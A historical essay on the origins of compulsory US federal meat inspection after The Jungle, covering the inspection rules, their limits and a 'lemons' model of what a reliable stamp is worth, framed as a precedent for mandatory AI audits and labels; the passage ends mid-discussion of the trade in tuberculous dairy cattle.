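# Meat Inspection after The Jungle and the Case for Mandatory AI Audits and Labels

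## How a new meat industry came under federal inspection, 1879 to 1906

In the United States, federal employees inspect animals, carcasses and meat products before a company may sell the meat across state lines. This inspection became compulsory under the Meat Inspection Act, which President Theodore Roosevelt signed on June 30, 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted many readers. The large Chicago meat companies fought the first version of the bill but later praised the law. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now see a precedent here. If a compulsory government stamp reconciled the public to factory meat, they reason, compulsory audits and labels might reconcile it to AI products. The lesson that meat inspection offers about earning trust in a new technology depends largely on the order of events, which began in 1879 with foreign governments rather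 than American shoppers.

### A food that buyers could not judge

Before the 1880s, Americans usually bought fresh beef from a butcher who had recently killed the animal nearby. Ranchers sent live cattle east by rail, and the animals arrived bruised, thin and sometimes sick, according to Newman (2024) in *Playing the Defense*. Refrigerated rail cars let packers slaughter cattle centrally and ship chilled carcasses, called dressed beef, instead of live animals. The large packers, chiefly Armour, Swift and Morris, whom critics called the Beef Trust, killed the cattle in Chicago, where 157 men took a single cow apart in 78 operations. By the 1880s dressed beef rivalled local beef in New York and Boston, according to Law and Libecap (2006) in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*. Retail meat prices fell by 6 to 8 percent a year between 1883 and 1889, according to Newman.

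But the shopper in Boston could no longer see the animal, the plant or the workers. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Law and Libecap quote a congressman of the 1880s who said that a man who buys a shoe with a paper sole finds out when he wears it and can hold the seller to account, but would need a chemist to detect adulterated food. Buyers who cannot tell good from bad will pay only for average quality, so honest producers cannot recover the cost of making a better product and may leave the market. This is the "lemons" problem, named after bad used cars. Brand names and grocery chains were a partial remedy, but concern for their reputation keeps sellers honest only if customers eventually learn what they ate.

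Other remedies have names that are easy to confuse. In an inspection, an official who can stop the sale examines a product or plant. In an audit, an auditor checks a company's product or practices against a standard and writes a report. Certification is a formal statement that a product or process has met a standard. A label is the information printed on the package, whoever vouches for it.

Eastern butchers had reason to encourage the buyers' doubts. They called chilled beef "stale" or "dead" and hinted that the packers embalmed it, and several states banned Chicago beef until the Supreme Court overturned their laws in 1890. Customers liked the taste and the price and ignored the warnings (Wade 1991, *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*). Dressed beef won its American market before the federal government had inspected any of it, which makes it hard to credit the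 inspection stamp alone with creating buyers' trust.

### Europe shuts out American pork

The first serious demand for inspection came from abroad and concerned pork. People catch trichinosis by eating undercooked meat, usually pork, that contains the larvae of a parasitic worm. Germans, who often ate pork raw, suffered some 8,000 cases between 1860 and 1880, over 500 of them fatal. Italy closed its ports to American pork on February 20, 1879. Portugal, Spain, Germany and Greece had followed by 1881, and France joined them that February. In March the London *Times* printed a gruesome account of an American case that nobody ever confirmed, and the trade magazine Food Engineering links the story to further restrictions across continental Europe.

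Whether these governments feared trichinae or American competition has long been disputed. Spiekermann (2010), in *Dangerous Meat?*, counts meat quality among the most controversial issues between Germany and the United States over three decades. American diplomats told France in 1881 that its decree was unwarranted, and they were still complaining of "indefensible charges" in 1890, according to correspondence published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Newman sides with the diplomats. He argues that a tariff would visibly have raised food prices, while a health ban would also keep out American meat and was easier to defend. The French ban raised prices too. Opponents of a wider German ban observed in 1882 that meat in the French seaports had gone up 25 percent in the month after the decree, according to another document from the Office of the Historian. Yet Newman also concedes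 that the large packers, like other producers at home and abroad, did sell pork with trichinae in it, so the parasite was a real problem even though the bans also conveniently excluded a cheap competitor.

American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, and to $59 million by 1889. Newman attributes the drop to the bans, but they may not account for all of it, since the figures cover every kind of meat and Great Britain, a large customer, imposed no comparable ban. Exporters could not recover the lost trade through argument and needed a certificate that a foreign government would accept.

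Congress moved slowly, first founding the Bureau of Animal Industry, an office of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), in 1884 to control livestock disease. In August 1890 it provided for inspection of salted pork, bacon and live animals for export. Germany objected that the law left carcasses unexamined, and in March 1891 Congress passed a second act, under which the Bureau examined animals for the export trade before and after slaughter. The act made inspection optional for meat sold between American states. Law and Libecap find that the act had the support of an odd coalition of cattlemen and local butchers, who hoped it would hamper the large packers, and the large packers themselves, who wanted their foreign markets back.

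In 1892, the Bureau began examining pork under the microscope for countries that required it, according to the National Agricultural Library's *Trichinellosis (Trichinosis) Timeline*. It did not do this for pork sold in the United States. By 1900, federal inspectors worked in 149 packinghouses in 46 cities, by Wade's count. So a good deal of American meat already carried a government mark when the scandals came, chiefly to satisfy foreign buyers.

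### The army's beef

Many American soldiers in Cuba and Puerto Rico fell ill during the Spanish-American War of 1898. General Nelson Miles blamed the Chicago packers and told a commission of inquiry that the refrigerated beef was what "you might call embalmed beef". The commission heard testimony, visited the packinghouses and concluded that the canned beef was generally good and that nobody had treated the refrigerated beef with chemicals. Miles then asked for a military court of inquiry, which ruled that his charge was unjustified. According to Wade's summary of the evidence, careless handling and eating from cans opened days earlier had made some men sick, but foul drinking water had caused most of the illness.

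Two official findings in the packers' favor did not restore their reputation. Wade quotes the historian Graham Cosmas, who concedes that the "sensational charges, not the sober refutations", stayed in people's minds. In *The Jungle*, Sinclair later repeated the claim that the beef had killed several times as many soldiers as Spanish bullets had. The packers' experience is a reason to doubt that a favorable audit will settle a public controversy.

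### The Jungle

In 1904 the editor of *Appeal to Reason*, a socialist newspaper, advanced Sinclair $500 for a novel about wage slavery. Sinclair chose the Chicago stockyards, where a packinghouse strike had just failed, and spent seven weeks there. How much he saw is uncertain. In his autobiography he claimed to have gone through the plants "again and again", but Wade found an interview from the summer of 1906 in which he admitted to three visits, one of them an ordinary guided tour. Much of his other material came from workers, a socialist pamphlet and articles by Adolphe Smith, a correspondent of the British medical journal *The Lancet*.

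The novel ran as a serial in 1905 and appeared as a book in February 1906. It follows Jurgis Rudkus, a Lithuanian immigrant who converts to socialism after the packinghouses and their neighborhood destroy his family. Only a few passages are about meat. In them, packers bribe federal inspectors to pass diseased cattle, poisoned rats go into the hoppers with the meat, chemists disguise spoiled meat, and men fall into the rendering vats and are made into lard. HeinOnline's *The Jungle and Food Safety* quotes a chapter in which "devilled ham" consists of waste ends of smoked beef, dyed tripe, unpeeled potatoes and the gullets of cattle.

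Sinclair wanted readers to pity the workers and abolish the system. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Upton Sinclair* quotes him as writing that October that he had aimed at the public's heart and "by accident" had "hit it in the stomach". But the effect was not entirely accidental. Wade cites a September 1905 letter in which Sinclair, trying to interest the publisher Macmillan, promised that the "spoiled meat sensations" would make the book a success.

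### Two investigations

Roosevelt, who had advance copies of *The Jungle*, was particularly worried about the accusations against federal inspectors and asked the Department of Agriculture to investigate. Sinclair recalled replying that this was like asking a burglar to determine his own guilt, a remark repeated in History News Network's *Deep Trouble in America's Slaughterhouses*. In a letter of March 10, displayed in the National Archives' *Meat-packing House Inspections*, he advised Roosevelt to send inspectors disguised as workingmen.

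The Department's committee inspected Chicago plants undisguised from March 12 to 22, according to the full title of the House Committee on Agriculture's *Report of Inspection of Conditions in Chicago Stockyards and Packing Houses*. It visited eighteen plants that used federal inspection and three that did not, and described them room by room. Conditions varied from room to room. One plant's hog-killing area had dirty windows and unpainted walls but a clean brick floor. Its canning section was whitewashed and well aired, but the meat receptacles in its cooking room were dirty. The three plants without federal inspection were unsanitary throughout. Roosevelt complained that he could get no clear answer from these findings, and had the same men reply to Sinclair and other critics charge by charge. They wrote in April that Sinclair had picked the worst conditions he could find anywhere and "willfully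 closed his eyes" to the good ones.

By then Roosevelt had decided to send men from outside the Bureau: Charles Neill, the Commissioner of Labor, and James Reynolds, a former settlement worker. They spent two and a half weeks in Chicago. In their report, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906), they promised to state as fact only what they had verified in person. They saw workers shovel meat from filthy wooden floors, climb in dirty shoes onto the tables where they cut it, and return from privies without sinks to plunge their hands into sausage meat. They watched a freshly cleaned hog fall from its rail and slide part way into a men's privy. Two employees picked it up and hung it, unwashed, with the other carcasses. In one well-known plant, the ingredients of "potted ham" included leathery scraps, pigskin and bits of rope.

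Neill and Reynolds were kinder about the federal inspectors' work. They wrote that the examination after slaughter appeared careful and conscientious, though there were too few inspectors and some small plants had none. They found that carcasses stayed fairly clean until they reached the cooling room, although the hog in the privy had been on its way there. Wade complains that they buried this approval of the chilled-meat trade under a heading about uncleanliness. She has a point, since dressed beef was the packers' great innovation and came out of the affair rather well.

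Reynolds and Neill's most serious complaint was about the label, which they called plainly deceptive. The law limited inspectors to the killing floor, and nobody from the government watched the canning, curing or sausage-making. Yet the cans carried a statement that federal inspectors had examined "the contents of this package", followed by the words "Quality guaranteed". In two plants, Reynolds and Neill found workers washing the old labels off unsold cans, heating the cans to "liven up" the contents, and preparing to put on fresh labels with the government's name. One superintendent admitted that his stock was more than two years old. American buyers in 1906 already had a federal mark on their canned meat, but it described an examination that had not taken place.

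In his letter to Representative James Wadsworth of June 8, 1906, Roosevelt acknowledged no significant disagreement between the two investigations. That is about right on individual facts, since both teams saw dirt and both saw clean rooms, but they disagreed about what was typical. Neill and Reynolds said they had reported the practices they found most common, not the faults of a single house, while the Department's investigators had called a similar charge of general filth "absolutely unfair as a generalization".

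Neither team was ideally placed to settle it. The Department was in effect judging its own service. Newman replies that the Bureau always wanted a bigger budget and could have used a dark report to get one, so that its mildness counts for something. Neill and Reynolds, for their part, had no experience of the meat trade, and Sinclair had sent them witnesses. On the other side, the packers knew of their visit in advance, as the writer Christopher Klein notes, and may have shown them something better than an ordinary working day. Mary McDowell, who ran the settlement house where Sinclair had taken his meals, toured the plants shortly afterwards and described an "almost humorous haste" to clean up. The Sunday Oregonian's *Written by Woman* (1906) identified her as the author of that letter after Roosevelt had passed it to Congress unsigned. (Newman accuses her of lying in it about when she had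 last been inside.)

### Which of Sinclair's charges held up

Sinclair's account of the filth was accurate, at least for the departments that made sausage and canned and cured products. He was also right about the doubtful ingredients, the dark and airless rooms, and the spitting on floors from which workers later shoveled meat. Harvey Wiley, the government's chief food chemist, had examined packinghouse products from 1900 and on the whole praised them, but even his findings support Sinclair on one point of labelling. He objected to beef and pork in cans marked "potted chicken".

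Other charges were denied outright. The Department's committee called the story of the poisoned rats a "deliberate misrepresentation of fact", and Neill and Reynolds, who reported unpleasant details freely, did not mention rats. Newman reports that the Department found only one case of a man falling into a vat, and that workers had recovered the body. Smith of *The Lancet*, a severe critic of the plants and one of Sinclair's sources, believed that they did destroy condemned carcasses. Before Sinclair repeated the claim that army beef had killed soldiers, two official inquiries had failed to support it.

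Some of the most serious allegations were never properly settled. In his *Special Message* (1906), reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt told Congress that he could not yet report on whether packers doctored tainted meat with chemicals. Wiley had found no preservatives, dyes or adulterants in 94 percent of his samples and only traces in the rest, but he later changed his mind about whether small amounts of some preservatives were harmless. The alleged bribery was neither proved nor disproved. Neill and Reynolds were told that outsiders abused the inspection of live animals, and they found many opportunities for abuse, but they received no specific evidence. Scientists disagreed about the danger of tubercular beef. Robert Koch, who had discovered the tuberculosis bacillus, argued in 1901 that people seldom if ever caught the disease from cattle, but most veterinarians thought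 he was wrong.

Law and Libecap found little evidence that dressed beef or canned meat was causing widespread poisoning. Roosevelt acted on The Jungle, but he told a friend that "three-fourths of the things" Sinclair said were "absolute falsehoods". That was too harsh, since his own investigators confirmed much of what Sinclair wrote, though they could not confirm the parts that people remember best.

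### From the Beveridge bill to the signing

On May 22, 1906, Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana introduced a bill for compulsory inspection of all meat in interstate and foreign trade. It gave the Department of Agriculture power over sanitation in the plants and required the packers to pay for inspection. The Senate passed it that month as an amendment to the agricultural appropriation bill. Roosevelt withheld Neill and Reynolds's findings to use as leverage. He wrote to Wadsworth, who chaired the House Committee on Agriculture, offering to keep the damning report private as long as the legislation went forward, because he feared that publishing it would hurt the trade. Sinclair did not share that fear, and in the last week of May he gave *The New York Times* his own lurid version of the unpublished findings.

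When the House committee resisted, Roosevelt sent the report to Congress on June 4. In his message, he asked for inspection "from the hoof to the can". He wanted a fee on each animal to pay for it, because if Congress funded inspection, it could later withhold the money. He said the fee would never exceed 8 cents. The packers denied all the President's charges, and The Houston Post (1906) printed their denial beside them. The committee made Roosevelt release the Department's more temperate reports as well, but the newspapers gave them little space. *The Outlook*, a weekly magazine, wrote of the public's suspicions: "Even if this suspicion is unfounded, nothing but Federal legislation can allay it."

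Wadsworth's committee, working with the packers, wrote a substitute under which the government would pay for inspection. Canned meat would not have to carry its date of manufacture, and the Secretary of Agriculture would decide about preservatives, as a cable in New Zealand's Wairarapa Age reported (*The Chicago Sensation*, 1906). For one year the Department could hire inspectors outside the civil service rules. The clause that caused the most trouble let any company that felt injured by an inspector's ruling challenge it in a federal circuit court.

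Roosevelt wrote to Wadsworth on June 14 that the substitute was "very, very bad". The Commoner's *Mr. Roosevelt and the Meat Inspection Bill* (1906) printed the exchange. Roosevelt objected that the bill did not seem to give inspectors access to the plants at all hours, and Wadsworth cited the page and line where it did. Wadsworth defended the court clause as at worst unnecessary, which does little to explain why his committee had included it. Three Democrats on the committee called the clause "a sword over the heads of the inspectors". They also asked why packers who had endangered the public health should receive $2 million a year from the Treasury to correct their own wrongs.

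The two sides compromised. On June 19 the House passed a revised substitute almost unanimously. It had removed what a dispatch from Washington, *Meat Inspection Bill Is Passed* (1906), called the "objectionable features" and adjusted the text to the President's wishes. The packers kept what mattered most to them, inspection at public expense and no dates on the cans. The Senate conceded both points late in the month. The finished act required federal employees to examine the animals before slaughter and every carcass after it, had the Department set sanitary rules for the plants, and extended inspection to the canning rooms. Beveridge called it the "most pronounced extension of federal power in every direction ever enacted". Roosevelt signed it on June 30, together with the Pure Food and Drugs Act. Two days earlier, in a letter to Neill (1906), Roosevelt had asked him to go back to Chicago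 on January 1, 1907, and report what had changed.

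## What the inspectors did and what the stamp certified

The new act took effect on July 1, 1906, and from October 1 nobody could lawfully ship uninspected meat across a state line. Congress left most of the detail to the Secretary of Agriculture. The Bureau of Animal Industry issued its first rules that July and a fuller set on April 1, 1908, according to a history by one of its division chiefs, *The Bureau of Animal Industry of the United States Department of Agriculture* (Houck, 1924). The 1908 rules are a good guide to what happened inside a plant, or at least to what the Bureau wanted to happen.

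A packer first applied for inspection. An inspector then visited the plant, reported on its sanitary condition and listed the alterations it needed. Officially, inspection could not start until the plant was clean, but Farrington (1908), the Bureau's assistant chief, wrote in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection* that "positive assurances" were enough in practice. Houck adds that some buildings could never have met the standard, and that the Bureau admitted them conditionally and pressed for gradual improvement. So in the early years the stamp could appear on meat from a plant that the Bureau thought inadequate. Once accepted, a packer received an official number for the plant, gave the inspectors a heated office rent free, and had to let them into every room at any hour.

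### One cow, from the pen to the stamp

Suppose a farmer sent an old dairy cow to a Chicago plant in 1908. Tuberculosis was common in such animals, and the inspection rules dealt with it at length.

The cow first stood in a pen with ten to 200 others, and a Bureau inspector walked among them and looked at each one. The act only permitted this examination of live animals, but the Department's rules required it. If she seemed sick, the inspector fixed a numbered metal tag marked "U.S. Suspect" to her ear. Workers then had to slaughter her separately, and the inspectors inside would know from the tag to look closely. An animal already dead or dying got a "U.S. Condemned" tag instead and could not become food.

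The more important examination came after slaughter, and the act required it for every carcass. When workers cut off the head, an inspector examined its glands, a common site of tuberculosis. As a worker gutted the animal, another inspector stood beside him and handled the organs. The work was fast and tiring, and the two inspectors often changed places. In *The Inspection Stamp as a Guide to Wholesome Meat*, a Bureau bulletin first issued in 1926, Mohler (1952) explained that disease usually shows first in the organs and called an inspection that missed them "hardly worth the name". Shoppers saw only retail cuts, so they could not make this check.

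When inspectors found signs of disease in a carcass, they wired a numbered "U.S. Retained" tag to it and sent the stub to the Bureau's office in the plant. Nobody could then wash or trim the carcass without permission. The carcass and all its parts went to a locked room, and only the Bureau held the key. A veterinarian could examine it there without keeping pace with the line.

For tuberculosis, the veterinarian's decision depended on how far the disease had spread. If the cow had been feverish or wasted, or if the bacilli had evidently travelled through her blood to organs such as the spleen or kidneys, he condemned the whole carcass. If the disease was confined to a few parts, he condemned those and passed the rest. In intermediate cases, the packer could cut away the diseased parts, steam the rest for at least four hours at 220 degrees Fahrenheit or more, and render it into tallow. For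 conditions the rules did not cover, the veterinary inspector in charge used his judgment.

Farrington told consumers that stamped meat came from "animals found healthy on post-mortem examination". This was too strong, since a cow with localized tuberculosis could pass. Mohler was more candid and compared such an animal to a potato with a bad spot, wholesome once the cook cuts the spot out. The rule had scientific backing. Before adopting its disease standards, the Department submitted them to seven outside scientists led by William Welch, a pathologist at Johns Hopkins University. According to Houck, they approved nearly everything and thought several sections could safely be less strict.

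A packer who disputed a condemnation could appeal to the inspector in charge, then to the chief of the Bureau or the Secretary of Agriculture, whose decision was final. The House committee's first substitute bill would have let the packer appeal to a federal circuit court.

The Bureau estimated that inspectors condemned about a quarter of the carcasses they retained. The inspector stamped each of these "U.S. Inspected and Condemned". A Bureau employee then watched it go into a steam tank, sealed the tank, and made sure the contents cooked at 288 degrees for at least six hours. Only a Bureau employee could break the seals. The contents became grease and fertilizer, which dye or another additive made unusable as food.

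If the cow passed, a Bureau employee, or a plant worker supervised by one, marked the carcass "Inspected and Passed" in purple ink, with the plant's number. The number let anyone trace the meat to the plant that had prepared it. In Mohler's bulletin, written largely as dialogue, a meat dealer complains that customers nearly always ask him to cut the mark off, and a federal inspector assures him that the ink is as harmless as fruit juice.

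### Cans, sausages and labels

Before 1906, government inspectors had stopped at the killing floor, as Reynolds and Neill complained. Now they followed the meat into the curing, canning and sausage rooms. The inspectors there were laymen with experience of the trade, who judged meat largely by sight and smell. They could re-examine passed meat whenever they chose and had to do so before shipment. If it had spoiled, they destroyed the mark and condemned the meat. In the fiscal year ending in June 1907, they condemned 14 million pounds. The Bureau also set up laboratories, where chemists tested samples of meat, water and curing materials.

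Several of the 1908 rules addressed conditions Reynolds and Neill had seen. If meat fell on the floor, the inspector had to condemn it or at least the soiled part. Toilets had to be separate from the workrooms and have soap and hot water. Canneries had to sterilize meat on the day they filled the cans. For the American market, packers could add salt, sugar, wood smoke, vinegar, pure spices, saltpeter and any coloring the Secretary had approved as harmless. For export, they could use other preservatives if the foreign buyer asked for them in writing and the buyer's country allowed them.

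The packer had to submit a proof of every label to the Department for approval before using it, and workers could attach labels only under supervision. Each label carried the plant's number, the words "U.S. Inspected and Passed" and the product's true name. "Lard", for instance, had to be only hog fat, and *A Practical Method for the Detection of Beef Fat in Lard* (Emery, 1908) gave the Bureau's chemists a way to check. A mixed product could not take its name from a minor ingredient, which ruled out selling beef and pork as "potted chicken".

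The act's standard was that meat be "sound, healthful, wholesome, and fit for human food". The stamp therefore covered the animal's condition, the cleanliness of the plant, the ingredients and the product's name. It did not cover tenderness or taste, and inspectors who relied on sight and smell could not rule out bacteria. Buyers also did not learn how old a can was, because the packers had won that point in Congress.

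### Why an interstate packer could not do without the stamp

The act bound carriers as well as packers. A railroad or steamship line could not accept meat going to another state unless inspectors had passed and marked it, and the shipper had to hand over a signed certificate to that effect. A company that broke the law risked a fine of up to $10,000, and its officers up to two years in prison. Bribing an inspector was a felony with a minimum sentence of one year. In *United States v. Lewis* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ban on altering or destroying inspection tags and labels applied to everybody, not only to people in the meat business.

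The government could do more damage to a packer by withdrawing its inspectors than by suing. The Secretary could remove inspectors from a plant that failed to destroy condemned meat, and had to refuse the stamp if dirty conditions had made the meat unfit. Under the 1908 rules, no department of an inspected plant could operate without a Bureau employee in charge of inspection there. A packer who lost the inspectors also lost the stamp, and could no longer sell meat in other states, before any court had heard the case. A small local butcher could survive that, but it would ruin a Chicago company that sold its beef in New York and Boston.

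The Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Roosevelt signed on the same day, did not provide for official approval before sale, as the National Archives' *Inspection of Carcasses* (1910) notes. Officials had to build a scientific and legal case against bad food to remove it from the market, according to the National Archives' *Pure Food and Drug Act* (1906). A meat packer, by contrast, needed the government's consent before selling, and delay hurt the packer rather than the public.

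By mid-century, when the service covered about 1,000 plants, there were seldom more than three or four prosecutions a month. Mohler's bulletin attributes the low number to willing compliance and severe penalties. The figure fits that explanation, but it would also fit a service that settled most problems on the spot or overlooked some of them.

### The size of the service

Congress gave meat inspection a permanent appropriation of $3 million a year. The government had never before spent more than $800,000 on it in a year, according to Houck. The money did not depend on an annual vote, which partly addressed Roosevelt's fear that Congress might underfund the service. The following figures come from Farrington and Houck, and each fiscal year ended on June 30.

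| | 1906 (old laws) | 1907 | 1908 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected plants | 163 | 708 | 787 |
| Cities and towns | 58 | 186 | 211 |
| Animals slaughtered under inspection | 42.9 million | 50.9 million | 54.0 million |
| Employees | 760 (Houck) or 981 (Farrington) | 2,290 | 2,280 |
| Spending | $771,661 | $2,159,474 | |

The two men, both Bureau officials, do not explain why their staff figures for 1906 differ, but the force more than doubled on either count. The number of plants rose nearly fivefold between 1906 and 1908, while the number of animals rose by only a quarter. The big slaughterhouses already had inspection, and the act mostly brought in small ones, along with plants that processed meat but did not slaughter animals. In 1907 the service cost about 4 cents per animal, half the maximum fee Roosevelt had promised.

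Veterinarians formed the core of the force. The Bureau hired graduates of recognized three-year colleges, and about half of those who took the civil service examination failed. Houck counts some 300 veterinary inspectors in 1906 and 620 in 1908. That works out to one for every 143,000 animals in 1906 and one for every 87,000 in 1908. These averages are crude, since some veterinarians supervised others and lay assistants did part of the work, but they suggest that no one could spend long on a carcass that looked normal.

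In fiscal 1906, the last year under the old laws, the inspectors condemned 194,151 animals, or about one in 220. In fiscal 1923 they condemned 294,851 whole carcasses out of more than 73 million, or about one in 250. The health of the herds may have changed in between, and the government had begun a campaign against cattle tuberculosis. Still, these rates do not suggest that the 1906 act made the killing-floor examination much stricter. Reynolds and Neill had thought it was already careful. The act mainly added control over the rooms beyond the killing floor, and over plants that had never had an inspector.

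### A parasite left to the cook

The Bureau stopped examining export pork under the microscope for trichinae on June 30, 1906, just as the new law arrived. It had examined about 38 million pounds in an average year. (The work began in Chicago in June 1891, according to Houck, not in 1892, the year in the National Agricultural Library's timeline.) The Library records that Charles Stiles, a government zoologist, had concluded in 1898 that the method was inadequate. American shoppers lost no direct protection, since the Bureau had never examined their pork this way. But from 1906 much more of that pork carried a federal stamp, which was no evidence that it was free of trichinae. The Department advised cooking pork until it was no longer red.

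Some people went on eating sausage and ham that contained raw pork, and around 1916 the Bureau required plants to use heat, cold or an approved cure to kill the parasite in products that people customarily ate without cooking. Houck knew of no case of trichinosis from pork treated this way. The rule did not cover ordinary fresh pork. In 1943 the National Institute of Health reported that about one American in six was infected.

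Houck saw no reason to doubt the decision to give up the microscope. Olmstead (2009), in *The First Line of Defense*, generally admires the Bureau and calls most of the era's livestock and food-safety rules "spectacular successes", but calls its failure to deal with trichinosis its "main blunder". The two judgments are compatible, because dropping the test and failing to replace it were separate decisions. There was a case for dropping an unreliable test that might have encouraged people to eat raw pork. It is harder to defend the ten years in which the Bureau stamped ready-to-eat pork without requiring any treatment in the test's place. Trichinosis has since almost vanished from commercial herds. *You Can Stop Overcooking Pork*, from Pork Business, reports that government scientists sampled 3.2 million pigs from farms in an industry quality program and found no infection.

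### Meat that never crossed a state line

The federal government's power rested on interstate and foreign commerce, so a slaughterhouse that sold all its meat within one state needed no federal inspector. The act also exempted farmers who slaughtered on their own farms, and it let the Secretary excuse retail butchers who supplied their own customers across a state line. Exempt farmers and butchers still committed a crime if they knowingly shipped diseased meat for people to eat, and the butchers had to keep their premises clean and open to the Bureau.

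To measure the gap, Farrington estimated how many animals Americans had disposed of in 1907 and subtracted those that federal inspectors had seen, farmers had killed or exporters had shipped alive. That left about 26 million cattle, calves, sheep and hogs for local butchers, or one for every two that were federally inspected. The gap was plainly large, though the estimate is rough, partly because the latest census figures on farm slaughter dated from 1890.

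Conditions in slaughterhouses without federal inspection could be dreadful. Indiana's board of health visited 327 of them and found that 23 met the state's sanitary standard. At many of the others, hogs ate offal in the mud under the building. In one eastern city, three inspectors, all former butchers, supervised 275 such houses, which killed nearly 1.9 million animals a year. In another, the sole inspector had been a hotel porter. Farrington was arguing for state and city inspection and no doubt chose striking examples, although the Indiana count was not his own.

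A butcher at one of these houses told an investigator that men slaughtered there because federal inspectors would condemn sick cattle. If that was common, federal inspection moved some diseased animals into the local trade instead of removing them from the food supply, and buyers there had less protection than the large packers' customers. Buyers who knew about the purple stamp could avoid this meat by looking for it. But Mohler's bulletin reported that even in the 1940s many people believed all meat was federally inspected, and it put the true share at about 70 percent of the animals slaughtered.

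Some states and cities ran good inspection services of their own, often on the federal model and with stamps of a different shape, but federal law did not require them to. Congress closed most of the gap with the Wholesome Meat Act of 1967, which extended the requirements to meat produced and sold within a state, as AgGateway's *Federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906* notes. A state could keep its own inspectors if its program was at least equal to the federal one. Otherwise the USDA would take over inspection. The U.S. Code now requires inspection of carcasses that plants prepare as "articles of commerce", whereas the 1906 act covered only interstate and foreign commerce. Inspectors now pass a carcass if they find it "not adulterated", a term that replaces the old list of adjectives.

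## The view that compulsory inspection restores trust in an industry

The simplest reading of 1906 is that factory meat was a real hazard and that the government could protect shoppers who could not protect themselves. Economists call this the public-interest view of regulation. Law and Libecap also consider two less flattering accounts of the food laws. In one, producers wanted rules that would hurt their rivals. In the other, officials and journalists stirred up alarm to win bigger budgets and sell newspapers. Law and Libecap find some truth in all three, but the case for copying meat inspection in AI rests mainly on the public-interest view.

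This view starts from a change in how Americans got their food. In 1885 Ellen Richards, a leader of the home economics movement, wrote, "We buy everything, and have no idea of the processes." Some sellers took advantage, and government chemists found watered milk, butter stretched with oleomargarine, and "pure leaf lard" that contained cottonseed oil. Danger was harder to establish than cheating. Law and Libecap, citing the historian James Harvey Young, describe congressional hearings around 1900 at which physicians and scientists disagreed about preservatives such as borax. But a shopper who pays for lard and gets cottonseed oil has lost money even if the oil is harmless.

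Law and Libecap object that the public-interest view does not explain why the courts were not enough. They also give part of the answer, which is that by 1900 much food came from other states, where the buyer's own courts and officials had little power. The cost of a lawsuit must have mattered too, since hardly anyone would sue over a ten-cent can.

### What a reliable stamp is worth

The economist George Akerlof described the "lemons" problem in 1970. An example with canned meat shows how an inspection stamp can help with it, and how accurate the stamp has to be.

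Suppose half the cans on sale are sound. A sound can is worth 10 cents to a buyer and costs the packer 7 cents to make. An unsound can is worth 2 cents and costs 1 cent to make. If buyers could see inside, buyer and packer would share a gain of 3 cents on each sound can. But buyers cannot tell the cans apart, so they will pay at most the average value, (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 cents. Packers will not keep selling sound cans for less than they cost to make, so eventually only unsound cans remain, and the price falls to 2 cents or less.

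If inspectors stamp only sound meat, and the stamp costs 1 cent a can, a stamped can costs the packer 8 cents and is worth 10 cents to the buyer. Packers of sound meat then return to the market, and each can they sell yields a gain of 2 cents.

Real inspectors make mistakes. Suppose packers submit 300 sound cans and 300 unsound ones, and the inspectors pass all the sound cans and some of the unsound ones.

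| Unsound cans passed, out of 300 | Average value of a stamped can | Can sound packers cover their 8 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cents | Yes |
| 60 | 8.7 cents | Yes |
| 100 | 8 cents | Only just |
| 150 | 7.3 cents | No |
| 300 | 6 cents | No |

If inspectors pass a share *q* of the unsound cans, a stamped can is worth (10 + 2*q*) / (1 + *q*) cents on average. That falls below 8 cents once *q* exceeds one third. The sound packers then leave the market again, and the money spent on inspection is wasted. If inspectors pass every can, a stamped can is worth 6 cents on average, the same as if there were no stamp. Canned meat was in roughly that position before the 1906 act, when it carried a misleading federal label.

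Inspection works better if inspectors destroy the unsound cans they catch. A packer who spends 2 cents making and submitting an unsound can that would sell for 8 cents then needs at least a one-in-four chance of getting it through to break even. If inspectors catch more than three-quarters of unsound cans, packers will lose money on them and submit fewer.

The result also depends on who pays for inspection. If taxpayers bear the extra cent, as they did under the 1906 act, a sound packer needs only 7 cents a can and can stay in business as long as inspectors pass no more than 60 percent of the unsound cans. Good sales are therefore weak evidence that the inspectors are doing their job.

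The example assumes that buyers know how much bad meat gets through, but buyers of a credence good do not. The price they will pay depends on how accurate they believe the inspection is. A newspaper scandal can lower that estimate, and a respected government seal can raise it, without any change in the meat.

American beef fits the model badly, because dressed beef won its customers before inspection was compulsory. Perhaps brand names such as Swift's gave buyers some of the assurance that an inspection stamp would have given, or perhaps most buyers did not think the risk was large. The trade in live dairy cows fits the model much better.

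### The dealer in tuberculous cattle

Tuberculosis was spreading through American dairy herds in the early twentieth century. People caught it from cattle mainly through milk, and children were the most vulnerable. Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”*, estimate that tuberculosis caught from cattle killed about 15,000 people a year around 1917. They call this a lower bound but acknowledge that scientists still disagree about how much human tuberculosis came from cattle.

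Most cows with tuberculosis looked healthy. From the early 1890s American farmers could test them with tuberculin, a preparation made from the broth in which the bacillus had grown, to which infected animals usually reacted. The test made the lemons problem worse, because a dose of tuberculin kept a cow from reacting again for two or three months. An owner could test his herd privately, pick out the infected animals and sell them to a buyer whose own test would find nothing. People in the trade called this "plugging" the test.

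Differences between state laws made the fraud profitable. Wisconsin encouraged testing and briefly required a test before dairy cattle were sold, but it exempted animals leaving the state. Illinois had no lasting restrictions on incoming cattle until 1914, and in 1911 its legislature forbade cities to require tuberculin tests. A healthy dairy cow was worth about $60. If she reacted to the test, a Wisconsin farmer could expect about $45 in state compensation, while an Illinois farmer who sent her to slaughter got about $20 for the meat. According to a St. Louis newspaper, dealers near Elgin, Illinois, would take a cow that had reacted for only $5 or $10 below the market price.

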